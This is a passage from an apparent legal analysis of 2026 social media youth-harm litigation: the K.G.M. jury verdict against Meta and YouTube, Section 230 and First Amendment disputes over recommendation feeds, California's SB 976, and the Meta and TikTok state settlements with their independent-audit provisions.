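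Meta maintained that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", a statement it repeated in ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). That may well be true, but the substantial factor test does not require a single cause. Meta's better argument was that Kaley would have become just as ill without Instagram. Kaley testified that bullying online made her feel bad but being away from social media felt worse, so she kept scrolling.

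Kuhl had faced a similar argument before trial, when ByteDance pointed out that Kaley had mental health problems before she joined TikTok. Kuhl let the jury decide whether TikTok had added to them. She also compared the task to an ordinary employment case. A woman who becomes depressed after losing her job may also be going through a divorce, and jurors have to decide how much of the depression the employer caused. Kuhl admitted that separating the effects of design from those of content "may not be an easy task", but thought it was the same kind of task as in the employment case.

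One difference is that people who have lived through a job loss or a divorce have some idea of what each can do to them, whereas jurors have no comparable experience of using the same feed with and without autoplay. Jurors therefore depend much more on experts, internal documents and the claimant's own account.

Much of the original evidence was also gone. Kaley started on YouTube in about 2012, around the time the company moved from clicks to watch time, and nobody could show the jury exactly what she would have seen with a different design. Her side relied on her testimony and on features that had lasted for years. The missing history also hurt the defence when YouTube and Snap objected that their platforms differed from the ones Goldfield had described. Kuhl said she could not properly assess the objection because nobody had given her evidence of which features the platforms had at various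 times.

### Warnings and internal research

Kaley's second claim, failure to warn, depends even less on the history of the feed. Whatever the feed contained, the companies could have warned that endless scrolling may harm a child's mental health. She had to show that the companies knew or should have known of the danger, that users would not recognise it, that a reasonable company would have warned them, and that the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in her harm.

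The companies argued that a warning would have made no difference, since Kaley had not read Instagram's terms of service and neither she nor her mother had read TikTok's. Her expert replied that a useful warning would have to be large and prominent. Her mother said that she learned of the dangers from an episode of *60 Minutes*, long after Kaley had started using the apps, and that she would never have given her daughter a phone had she known earlier. That is easy to say in hindsight, and many parents who have heard such warnings still buy phones. But a clear warning when Kaley was 9 could have reached her mother while she still had a good deal of control.

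Kaley's lawyers relied heavily on the companies' own records to prove what the companies knew. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) describes a hearing at which lawyers displayed internal discussions of negative links between the platforms and users' mental health. At trial, the jury saw YouTube's goal of passing a billion hours of daily watch time by the end of 2016, when Kaley was 10 or 11. Kuhl let experts discuss such documents to explain their opinions, but barred Goldfield from testifying about the companies' knowledge and Bagot from testifying about their intent.

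Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that the company does not design its platforms to maximise time spent. Two jurors said afterwards that he seemed to have changed parts of his testimony. Google's lawyer pointed to safety tools such as parental controls and YouTube Kids, some of them more than a decade old. Such tools can be evidence that a company took care, but also that it knew of a risk.

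A company that studies how its feed affects teenagers creates evidence that claimants can use, so avoiding such research has a legal advantage. The "should have known" standard limits this advantage, because a company can be liable for what it failed to find out. But punitive damages require proof of more than carelessness, and internal documents matter a great deal for that proof.

### The verdict form

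The jurors answered the same seven questions about each company, recorded in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). In simplified wording, they were:

1. Was the company negligent in designing or operating its platform?
2. Was this negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did the company know, or should it have known, that the platform was dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
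4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger?
5. Did it fail to warn of the danger adequately?
6. Would a reasonable platform designer or operator have given a warning or instructions for safe use?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

On its ninth day of deliberations, the jury answered yes to all seven questions for both companies. It split 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3 on damages. California requires nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case, so the damages award passed with the minimum number of votes.

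A yes to either question 2 or question 7 was enough for damages, so the companies may have to defeat both the design claim and the warning claim on appeal. None of the questions was about a particular feature or year, so the jurors did not have to say whether the main problem was autoplay, notifications or the recommender system, or whether the harm came mostly when Kaley was 9 or 15.

The jurors then used Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* to value the harm and divide responsibility for it. They also found, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. This finding allowed them to award punitive damages, which they set after about 40 minutes of further deliberation.

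| | Meta | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Compensatory damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Sum | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The 70% was Meta's share of responsibility relative to YouTube, since the form named only those two companies and their shares had to add up to 100%. The jury did not find that Instagram had caused 70% of Kaley's illness, and it gave no percentage for her childhood, TikTok or Snapchat. Any allowance for other causes had to be made earlier, when the jury valued the harm. Two jurors said the panel reached the $6 million by considering what an average person might earn, what Kaley had gone through and the kind of job she can now hold. For comparison, Meta's shareholders' equity was about $217 billion.

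### Time limits for slow injuries

Kaley avoided a common difficulty, the deadline for filing, by suing before she turned 18. California generally allows two years to file a personal injury claim, and for most claims by children this period starts on their eighteenth birthday. Someone who turned 18 in June 2024 and already knew that an app had harmed her had until June 2026 to sue.

If the injury is hard to recognise, the limitation period starts when the person suspects, or should suspect, that someone's wrongdoing caused it. Widespread publicity can then weaken claimants' cases. In an adult's case, a company could use the television programme that supported Kaley's warning claim to argue that the claimant should have suspected the cause years earlier.

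A later illness may have its own limitation period. In a 2011 tobacco case, California's Supreme Court held that an earlier smoking-related disease did not start the limitation period for a separate disease discovered later. A claimant with anxiety at 19 and an eating disorder at 25 might use this rule, but mental illnesses overlap, and a company would probably argue that the two were one injury. People whose harm took a long time to appear also benefit because California has no general cut-off like the EU directive's ten-year limit.

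### The appeals and the remaining cases

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Meta argued that messages, likes and photos from other users had caused the addiction, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP. Kuhl refused on 9 June, Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reported. She found substantial evidence that design features had harmed Kaley regardless of what Kaley had viewed, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Kuhl also upheld the punitive damages, citing evidence of a "willful and conscious disregard" for minors' safety, according to *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) by Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents Kaley.

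At this stage a judge checks whether the evidence could support the verdict, so Kuhl did not have to agree with the jury about the science. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July. YouTube followed on 13 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Both appeals were still pending in early December.

No other Los Angeles test case has reached a verdict. The second claimant, a Florida minor known as R.K.C., settled with Google, TikTok and Snap. He then dropped his claims against Meta in July without payment, days before jury selection (Daily Journal, *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny*). In the next case, Meta settled on 30 October, during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap settled with the two remaining claimants on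 2 November (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

Kaley's verdict shows that a jury can find for a claimant who cannot produce her old feeds and who had other problems. It also gives lawyers a rough figure to use in settlement talks, but R.K.C. received nothing from Meta. The verdict does not bind other juries, and each of the other claimants still has to prove specific causation. It also does not settle the scientific dispute, because the jurors were comparing the experts who testified and did not all agree.

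Claims by schools are even less certain, because they must also link students' compulsive use to the schools' own costs. In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to end the Breathitt school district's case before trial. But a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four other districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

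Belcher reports in *Florida minor drops Meta claims days before bellwether trial* that more individual test trials are due in Los Angeles in 2027. The appeal in Kaley's case may matter more than those trials, because a published decision by the Court of Appeal would bind every trial judge in California. If the appeal judges treat endless feeds as Gonzalez Rogers did, much of the design claim would fail, and later claimants would have to rely mainly on the lack of a warning.

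## Anderson v. TikTok and the addictive-feed laws: whose speech is a learned feed?

Kaley can keep her verdict only if American law allows claims like hers, which depends largely on Section 230 and the First Amendment. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prohibits treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a man posts a lie about his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue him but not Meta. A newspaper that printed the same lie in a reader's letter could be liable. Congress wanted online services to be able to remove some offensive posts without becoming responsible for the posts they left up.

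The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and because courts are part of the government, it can also limit awards of damages. It protects people who select and arrange the speech of others, such as newspaper editors and parade organisers. A law that restricts speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. A law that restricts speech regardless of content faces a milder test, intermediate scrutiny. The First Amendment hardly limits the regulation of activities that express nothing.

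A learned feed is hard to classify under this scheme because users make the videos but the platform's software chooses and orders them. If that choice is the platform's own expression, a claimant can argue that Section 230 does not cover it, but the platform can invoke the First Amendment. If the feed merely reflects what users do, the platform's Section 230 argument is stronger and its First Amendment argument weaker. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* describes the two protections as inversely related.

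### Anderson v. TikTok

In December 2021, TikTok's "For You" page showed ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the Blackout Challenge, in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried the challenge and died. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued TikTok and ByteDance, alleging among other things that the algorithm was defectively designed because it recommended such videos to children.

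A federal trial judge in Pennsylvania dismissed the case under Section 230, writing that the wisdom of such immunity was a matter for Congress. In August 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit revived it. The majority's argument, which Pospis Law's *3d Circuit Permits Lawsuit Against TikTok to Proceed; Section 230 Ruled Inapplicable* quotes at length, has three steps:

1. Section 230 covers only information "provided by another".
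2. In Moody v. NetChoice, decided less than two months earlier, the Supreme Court had held that a platform engages in expression of its own when it curates other people's posts.
3. TikTok's algorithm chose and arranged the videos on Nylah's page, so the recommendation was TikTok's own speech.

The judges added that the answer might be different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it. Judge Paul Matey agreed with much of the result but not with this reasoning. He thought Section 230 protects a service that hosts a video but not one that knowingly pushes it to children. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether TikTok was liable or whether the First Amendment protected it.

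Many lawyers disliked the reasoning. One critic quoted in MediaPost's *Court Narrows Section 230, Revives Suit Against TikTok Over Algorithms* pointed out that every service has to use algorithms to curate posts, so none would qualify for Section 230 under the majority's logic. In *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, the law professor Eric Goldman also objected to the outcome, noting that the challenge is older than TikTok and arguing that holding the wrong party liable does not serve justice.

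The majority also assumed that a recommendation must be either the platform's speech or someone else's. A newspaper's letters page is both, since readers write the letters and an editor selects them. The Section 230 question is whose information the claim is about, and a court can answer it without settling the separate First Amendment question of whether the selection expresses anything.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, defended the outcome on different grounds. Its *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* argued that the family's claim concerned TikTok's own conduct in designing a system that repeatedly promoted harmful videos to vulnerable users. This is a sounder basis, because it does not require a court to call the feed speech, which would give TikTok a First Amendment defence. Still, the case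 is a poor model for cumulative harm, because a single Blackout Challenge video can kill a child, whether it comes from a feed or from a friend.

### The question that Moody left open

Moody concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court said that Facebook and YouTube express themselves when they enforce their content rules in their main feeds, much as an editor does by rejecting an article. But in a footnote, the Court said it was not addressing "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online" and that apply no independent content standards.

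Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, raised the same question in a separate opinion, asking what should happen if an algorithm simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also suggested that technology may weaken the connection between human judgement at a company and what its software does, and she expected the answer to vary from platform to platform.

The majority in Anderson thought that TikTok's feed fell outside the footnote because the algorithm also used age, other demographic data and metadata. This distinction is weak, because a user's age is just another fact for predicting what they will watch, and using it does not mean that TikTok applied any standard to the videos.

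### Courts that applied Section 230 to recommendations

The claimant in M.P. v. Meta, decided in February 2025, was the daughter of Clementa Pinckney, one of nine people Dylann Roof murdered at a Black church in Charleston in 2015. She argued that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised Roof by showing him racist material. Her claim is much closer to cumulative harm than the one in Anderson, since no one suggested that a single post had radicalised him.

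The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her state-law claims. It reasoned that arranging and ranking posts is part of publishing, whether an editor or an algorithm does it. She framed her claim as one about a defective product, but she could not explain the harm without the racist posts. The court also found that her complaint did not adequately connect Roof's use of Facebook with the murders. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

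Patterson v. Meta arose from the murder of ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022. Survivors and relatives argued that several platforms had addicted the gunman and fed him racist material. In July 2025 a New York appeals court dismissed their claims by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protected the platforms if the recommendations were other people's content, and that the First Amendment protected them if the recommendations were the platforms' own speech, as in Anderson. The majority called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in the companies' favour. The two dissenting judges would have let the claims proceed as claims about an addictive product.

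The majority was too quick to treat a company's "own speech" as "protected". Companies can be liable for some of their own speech, such as defamation and false advertising. But American courts have been reluctant to award damages for dangerous ideas or information. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable to readers who needed liver transplants after relying on it. Anderson's lawyers could face the same objection.

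### Laws that define a feed by its data

In 2024, New York passed the SAFE for Kids Act and California passed the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, usually called SB 976. Both laws restrict feeds for everyone under 18. They regulate what platforms may do in future, so nobody has to prove that a feed made a particular child ill.

Under SB 976, a feed is "addictive" if the service recommends, selects or prioritises users' posts based, even in part, on information the user provided or that is "otherwise associated with the user or the user's device". New York's law uses almost the same words. Neither definition requires evidence of addiction or harm, or depends on the topic of the posts.

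SB 976 favours what users ask for over engagement signals. It exempts private messages, posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow, and search results that do not draw on the user's data. Suppose a 15-year-old follows 40 accounts. The platform may show her all their posts in chronological order without a parent's consent, but it needs that consent to move the dieting posts to the top because she lingered on two of them yesterday.

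For users without parental consent, this cuts the feedback loop through their own profile, but apparently not the loop through everyone else's behaviour. A platform could still rank posts by overall popularity. If dieting videos hold most people's attention slightly better than other videos, such a feed would show more of them to every teenager, but no more to the girl who lingers on them than to the rest.

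SB 976 also sets a default limit of one hour a day on addictive feeds, which a verified parent can change. Until the end of 2026 its restrictions apply only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, companies must apply them to everyone they have not reasonably determined to be an adult.

### NetChoice v. Bonta

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged SB 976 before it took effect. In September 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit left most of the law in place. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote in the court's opinion, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), that algorithms lie on a spectrum. An algorithm that carries out human editorial directions is more likely to be expressive, while one that responds solely to users' behaviour probably is not.

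A court needs to know how a feed works to place it on this spectrum. NetChoice therefore could not argue the point on behalf of its members, and each company would have to bring its own case. NetChoice also failed to show that the law was invalid in general, which required comparing the law's lawful and unlawful applications across the whole internet. Nelson raised questions about ESPN, Airbnb and chess.com, and admitted that current doctrine may make proving this unrealistic.

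The court did block one provision, a default setting that would have hidden the number of likes and shares on posts from minors. A like count communicates something, even though it looks like a design feature comparable to autoplay. SB 976 restricted it because of what it communicates, so the court applied strict scrutiny and held that California could have used less restrictive means, such as encouraging voluntary filters. It upheld a default setting that hides minors' own posts from strangers, because that rule applies whatever the posts are about.

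### Is a feed a message or a mirror?

Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*, 2025) and described their own systems in detail. Meta (2025) argued that its feeds were the same kind of edited compilations that the Supreme Court had protected in *Moody*. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the federal trial court in San Jose refused to block the restrictions on personalised feeds.

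In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) considered each company's claim that its feed conveys a message along the lines of "we think you will find this interesting". He replied that the companies decide to show whatever is interesting but let prediction software determine what that is, so a series of cat videos doesn't reflect a belief by the platform's board that cats are good. He called the feed "merely a mirror" in which users see what they already seem to like.

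The companies objected that people design these systems and choose their goals. Davila answered that a decision to maximise engagement is not itself a message. The companies also argued that ranking cannot be separated from content moderation, which Moody protects. Davila found that it can, because moderators first remove what the company's rules prohibit, such as hate speech, and the software then ranks the rest by predicted engagement. SB 976 does not affect the removal stage. The *Brief of Electronic Privacy Information Center and Law & Technology Scholars* (2026), which Davila quoted, similarly argued that the ranking systems evaluate users rather than messages.

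The mirror comparison is imperfect because the same user would get a different feed if the company weighted likes and shares differently. If recommendations also change users' preferences, the feed helps create the interests it reflects. The companies could also point out a tension in California's case, since the state defends the law because feeds affect children, but a feed that only reflected children's interests would have little effect on them.

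But none of this makes the feed expressive. A casino's choice of slot-machine odds affects how long people play, but it isn't a statement about anything. Davila's conclusion could stand without the mirror analogy if he reasoned that the weights reflect judgements about behaviour rather than about the videos. That argument would be weaker for a company that gives extra weight to, say, reliable news. Davila ruled only on the evidence so far and noted that further facts could show the provisions to be unconstitutional.

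The main decisions have treated recommendations in different ways:

| Decision | View of the recommendations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson (Third Circuit, 2024) | The platform's own speech | Section 230 does not apply; First Amendment undecided |
| M.P. (Fourth Circuit, 2025) | Publishing of other people's speech | Section 230 bars the claims under state law |
| Patterson (New York, 2025) | Publishing or, failing that, the platforms' own speech | Section 230 or the First Amendment bars the claims |
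| SB 976 order (federal trial court, 2026) | A reflection of users' behaviour | First Amendment challenge unlikely to succeed; Section 230 not at issue |

Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* observes that Davila's order casts doubt on whether courts will accept the supposed trade-off between the two protections. A platform could lose both if a court held that ranking by engagement expresses nothing and that a claim about compulsive use concerns the platform's design rather than its role as a publisher. Another court could follow the letters-page comparison and grant both.

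### Teenagers' right to receive speech

Even if a platform's ranking expresses nothing, the videos are still speech, and the First Amendment also protects people who want to watch them. This is the main argument of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group that supports the challenge to SB 976. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) presents the law as a ban on teenagers receiving speech that other users have posted. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026), free-speech scholar Clay Calvert argues that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful content efficiently.

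Davila answered that SB 976 removes nothing from the platforms and that minors can still search for what they want. This underestimates the burden, because people can only search for things they know about. A gay teenager in a small town might never think to search for the videos that would help him most, and might not dare ask his parents for permission to receive recommendations.

The platforms also have a strong precedent in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court rejected the idea that a state may bar children from receiving speech unless their parents agree. California can distinguish that case, because the games law singled out violent content while SB 976 applies whatever the videos show. The state would then probably face intermediate scrutiny and have to show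 that its law does not burden much more speech than necessary. The mixed evidence on adolescent well-being would matter a good deal to that question. Davila did not have to weigh that evidence, because he found no protected expression.

### Appeals and new laws in late 2026

The three companies appealed. In August, Davila refused to suspend the restrictions during the appeal, finding no irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reported that the companies asked the Ninth Circuit in September to suspend them. California defended the law in October, telling the court that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

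California went further on 10 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1709, which bars platforms from providing addictive features to users under 16. Google, Meta and TikTok filed new suits on 4 November, and Google's complaint invokes Section 230 against the limits on personalised feeds and autoplay. According to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026), Google stresses parents' choice, Meta its editorial discretion, and TikTok the need to redesign its service for younger users.

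New York's law needed detailed rules from the state's attorney general, and these take effect on 25 January 2027. NetChoice sued in November 2026 to stop them (*NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules*, 2026). The rules also restrict overnight notifications. Davila blocked a similar restriction in California in 2024, and the state did not appeal, so the notification limit may be the most vulnerable part of New York's law.

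The Supreme Court could settle much of this, but in Gonzalez v. Google (2023) it agreed to consider whether Section 230 covers recommendations and then decided the case on other grounds. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed an early appeal by Meta because Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Companies in that circuit will therefore often have to go through a trial before an appeals court considers the defence.

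### Can a sequence be harmful whatever it contains?

Both the addictive-feed laws and claims like Kaley's depend on separating a feed's design from its content. The distinction works best for harm that comes from the amount of use. If a feed keeps a 13-year-old awake until 2 a.m. every night, she will be tired whether she watched football or make-up videos. A court can assess endless scroll, autoplay or a missing time limit without judging the content of any video.

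It works much less well for a feed that narrows. Suppose one girl's feed becomes 90% dieting videos and another's becomes 90% woodworking. The software behaved identically in both cases, but probably only the first girl is in danger, and any explanation of why has to mention dieting. Because the danger comes from the content as well as the repetition, a court that followed M.P. would probably reject the first girl's claim.

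Legislators could still limit repetition without choosing between topics, for example by barring any topic from filling more than 30% of a minor's feed. Software would have to sort videos by topic, but the rule would treat dieting and woodworking alike. As Nelson noted, the Supreme Court has rejected the view that a law is suspect merely because applying it requires examining speech, so a court might treat the cap as content-neutral. However, a minor who watches woodworking videos would lose some that did her no harm, and someone would have to decide whether "dieting" and "healthy recipes" are the same topic.

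A cap on dieting videos alone would be better aimed at the harm. But because it singles out a topic, it would face strict scrutiny, as the ban on like counts did. This gives American legislators a reason to prefer broad rules, such as SB 976, even where a narrow one would restrict less speech.

A platform might adopt a narrow rule of its own, such as limiting runs of dieting videos because it considers them unhealthy. The First Amendment would probably protect that choice, since it is the kind of judgement Davila regarded as expressive. A company might then add a few such rules and claim protection for its whole feed, but Davila has already rejected a version of that argument, holding that some moderation does not make the rest of a feed expressive.

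Claimants are safer complaining about compulsive use, as Kaley's lawyers did, than about how the feed changed what they wanted. Under that approach, a teenager who spent only half an hour a day on an app, nearly all of it watching dieting videos, would have a much weaker case, even if the recommender system had done more to make her ill.

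## The 2026 settlements with Meta and TikTok: remedies and monitoring

State governments also sued over compulsive use, and the remedies they obtained mostly limit the time teenagers spend on the apps. In 2023 a group of state attorneys general accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to hook young people and misleading the public about the risks. They also alleged that Meta had collected data on children under 13 without parental consent. Four of the states went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and eight days later Meta settled with nearly all of the group without admitting wrongdoing. TikTok and Alabama announced a settlement of a similar suit on 25 September, three days before trial.

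Kaley's jury could only award money, but these agreements also change how the apps work for teenagers. Judge Gonzalez Rogers signed Meta's agreement as a consent judgment on 26 August, so the states can enforce it as a court order.

### Payments that depend on competitors

The multistate agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. It guarantees them about $12 billion over ten years and could pay them up to $17.1 billion in total. Meta (2026) gives higher figures, 52 attorneys general and about $18 billion, because it includes Texas. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) also combines the two settlements.

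About $5 billion depends on two conditions, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Snap, TikTok and YouTube must all come under equivalent time limits and age checks, and any of them with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe the states comparable sums. If both conditions are met, Meta's own limits on teenagers would tighten.

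Under another clause, a state that gives TikTok easier terms than Meta on time limits, age checks or auditing must ease Meta's terms too. This discourages the states from trying different remedies with TikTok. For example, a state that offered TikTok a looser daily limit in exchange for changes to its ranking would have to relax its limits on Instagram.

TikTok's agreement with Alabama closely follows Meta's. TikTok will pay the state at least $100 million, and up to $183.8 million more if enough other states settle, according to ABC News' *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026). That is a large sum for one state, given that the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) put Alabama's share of the Meta settlement at $117 million. The TikTok agreement may not make Meta's extra payment any more likely, because TikTok agreed to a two-hour limit and Meta describes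 the condition for that payment as a one-hour limit.

### Time, interface, choice of feed and ranking

| Where the remedy acts | Meta | TikTok in Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Two hours a day; no access from midnight to 6 a.m.; pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes | The same limits and pauses |
| Interface | Like counts hidden; no cosmetic-surgery filters; autoplay can be turned off | No cosmetic-surgery filters |
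| Choice of feed | Optional chronological feed | Optional non-personalised feed |
| Ranking | Breaks in repeated exposure to certain sensitive topics | No specific limit reported |

Meta's two-hour limit covers Instagram and Facebook together, including any extra accounts that Meta can match to the same teenager. Only a parent can raise it. Messaging does not count towards the limit, and neither do videos of at least 22 minutes.

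A daily limit helps much less with a narrowing feed than with lost sleep. Suppose a girl uses Instagram for three hours a day and spends half of that time, 90 minutes, watching videos about dieting. The limit cuts her use to two hours. If dieting grows from half of her feed to 90%, she will watch 108 minutes of it a day, more than before the limit.

The two-hour daily limit changes Meta's incentives for only some users. If a teenager would use up the two hours anyway, a more absorbing feed doesn't increase their scrolling time that day. But if a teenager spends 40 minutes a day on the apps, Meta has as much reason as before to make the feed hard to leave.

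The main interface feature missing from the Meta settlement is infinite scroll, which was central to Kaley's case. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed this out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). A notice after 15 minutes of continuous use will interrupt the scrolling, but the feed still has no end. Autoplay stays on unless a teenager or parent turns it off.

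Teenagers can also choose a home feed that shows posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order. Meta must offer this within 10 days of identifying a new teen account and repeat the offer every 90 days, without preselecting an answer. Parents who use Meta's supervision tools can require the chronological feed. If a teenager accepts, the home feed stops adapting to what they watch. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, called this part of the deal "a major missed opportunity" (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). She noted that the option covers only the home feed, so it apparently leaves recommendations elsewhere in the apps unchanged.

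Few teenagers are likely to switch away from the personalised feed. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* cites internal Meta data showing that fewer than 2% of users adopted some safety tools and that fewer than 1% of young US users were under parental supervision. Regular prompts may work better than a setting people have to look for, but Rosenblat added that users tend to dislike chronological feeds. She would have preferred to let users build a feed from topics and people they choose, which would replace engagement signals with explicit feedback. California's SB 976 sets a stronger default because it requires a parent's consent before a minor gets the personalised feed, instead of leaving the minor to opt out.

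Only one of Meta's settlement terms directly addresses harm that builds up over a sequence of posts. It requires Meta to interrupt repeated exposure to "Sensitive Aggregate Content", which includes posts about nutrition, weight loss, muscular bodies and personal experiences of mental distress. Most of these posts are acceptable one at a time. Meta says Instagram already interrupts such exposure, and Facebook must do so by late February 2027.

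This duty is valuable but loosely defined. According to PPC Land, it does not limit what share of the feed similar posts can take up or how many can appear in a row. A feed that alternates dieting videos with cat videos never shows two dieting videos in a row, but half of it is still about dieting. Even so, the states obtained a rule for particular topics that would probably have faced strict scrutiny if a legislature had imposed it.

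Outside these topics, Meta can keep training its default feed on teenagers' behaviour. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) concludes that the system behind the harm "remains substantially intact". This seems true of both companies, since none of TikTok's reported terms changes what its default feed is trained on.

### How the auditor will work

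An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance. The offices of up to six attorneys general, from both political parties, will choose the auditor jointly with Meta, which pays the costs. If they cannot agree, the choice goes to dispute resolution. The auditor, the states and Meta then have 90 days to agree on methods and measures. If they do not agree by then, the auditor decides.

The auditor can examine systems, question staff, and see raw data, internal documents and messages, where reasonably relevant to the agreed terms. Meta may withhold legally privileged material but must describe what it withholds. The auditor has much better access than Kaley's lawyers had to the YouTube of 2012, because the auditor can request records while they still exist.

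Each audit report covers a year. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a corrective plan, have the auditor approve it and start carrying it out within 90 days. Meta does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. The public will get a summary of each report, including any recommendations and whether Meta adopted them.

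New Mexico took Meta to trial separately, and its court order does not provide for an independent auditor like the one in the multistate deal, according to Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*. The order also allows more total use each month, 90 hours compared with about 60 under the multistate deal. But New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the multistate deal omits protections his state won at trial.

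### Would an audit catch a slow change?

The auditor checks the agreed terms, and retraining the ranking model does not affect most of them. A two-hour limit works the same way whichever model ranks the videos, so Meta could comply fully while its feed became more harmful. The yearly audits that EU law requires of the largest platforms also cover a platform's duty to reduce systemic risks.

The duty on sensitive topics gives the auditor the best chance to detect effects that build up over time. To check compliance properly, the auditor would have to look at the worst-affected teenagers as well as the average. Suppose these topics make up 5% of the feed for each of 1,000 teenagers. Over a year, the share rises to 90% for 20 of them and falls to 4% for the other 980. The average rises only from 5% to 5.7%, which an auditor could easily mistake for random variation.

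Even then, the auditor would know only that the feeds had changed. To find out whether retraining caused the change, the auditor would need records of which models were in use and, ideally, a holdout group of users kept on an older version for comparison. The right to raw data should help the auditor get the records. But a holdout group would require Meta to run an experiment, and a right to inspect data does not clearly include the power to order one.

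The timetable is also slow. If a retrained model starts causing problems on the first day of a reporting year, the final report may come 15 months later and the correction 18 months later. At ten launches a week, Instagram's teams would have made about 780 other changes by then. The auditor can raise concerns with the states earlier, but only if it has noticed the problem.

Other parts of the agreement show that the parties could have asked for more. Meta must give the auditor data on how well the pauses work, with separate figures for teenagers who average more than 60 and more than 90 minutes a day. The rules on age checks go further by setting numerical targets for software. Within a year, commercial age-checking methods must mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds, and no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds, for adults. Accredited testers must check the methods every year.

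The states could have set a similar target for the feed, such as a maximum share of teenagers for whom sensitive topics exceed 30% of recommendations in any month. Meta would have to meet the target after every retraining, and the auditor could check whether it did without understanding the model. Choosing this target would be harder than choosing the one for age, because people disagree about how much sensitive content is too much, whereas everyone agrees on what a wrong age is.

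Meta has also promised to share consenting users' data with a new independent research foundation. This data might provide better evidence of long-term effects than the audits. But PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the agreement, so the states probably cannot enforce the promise through the judgment.

### Arguments over Meta's deal

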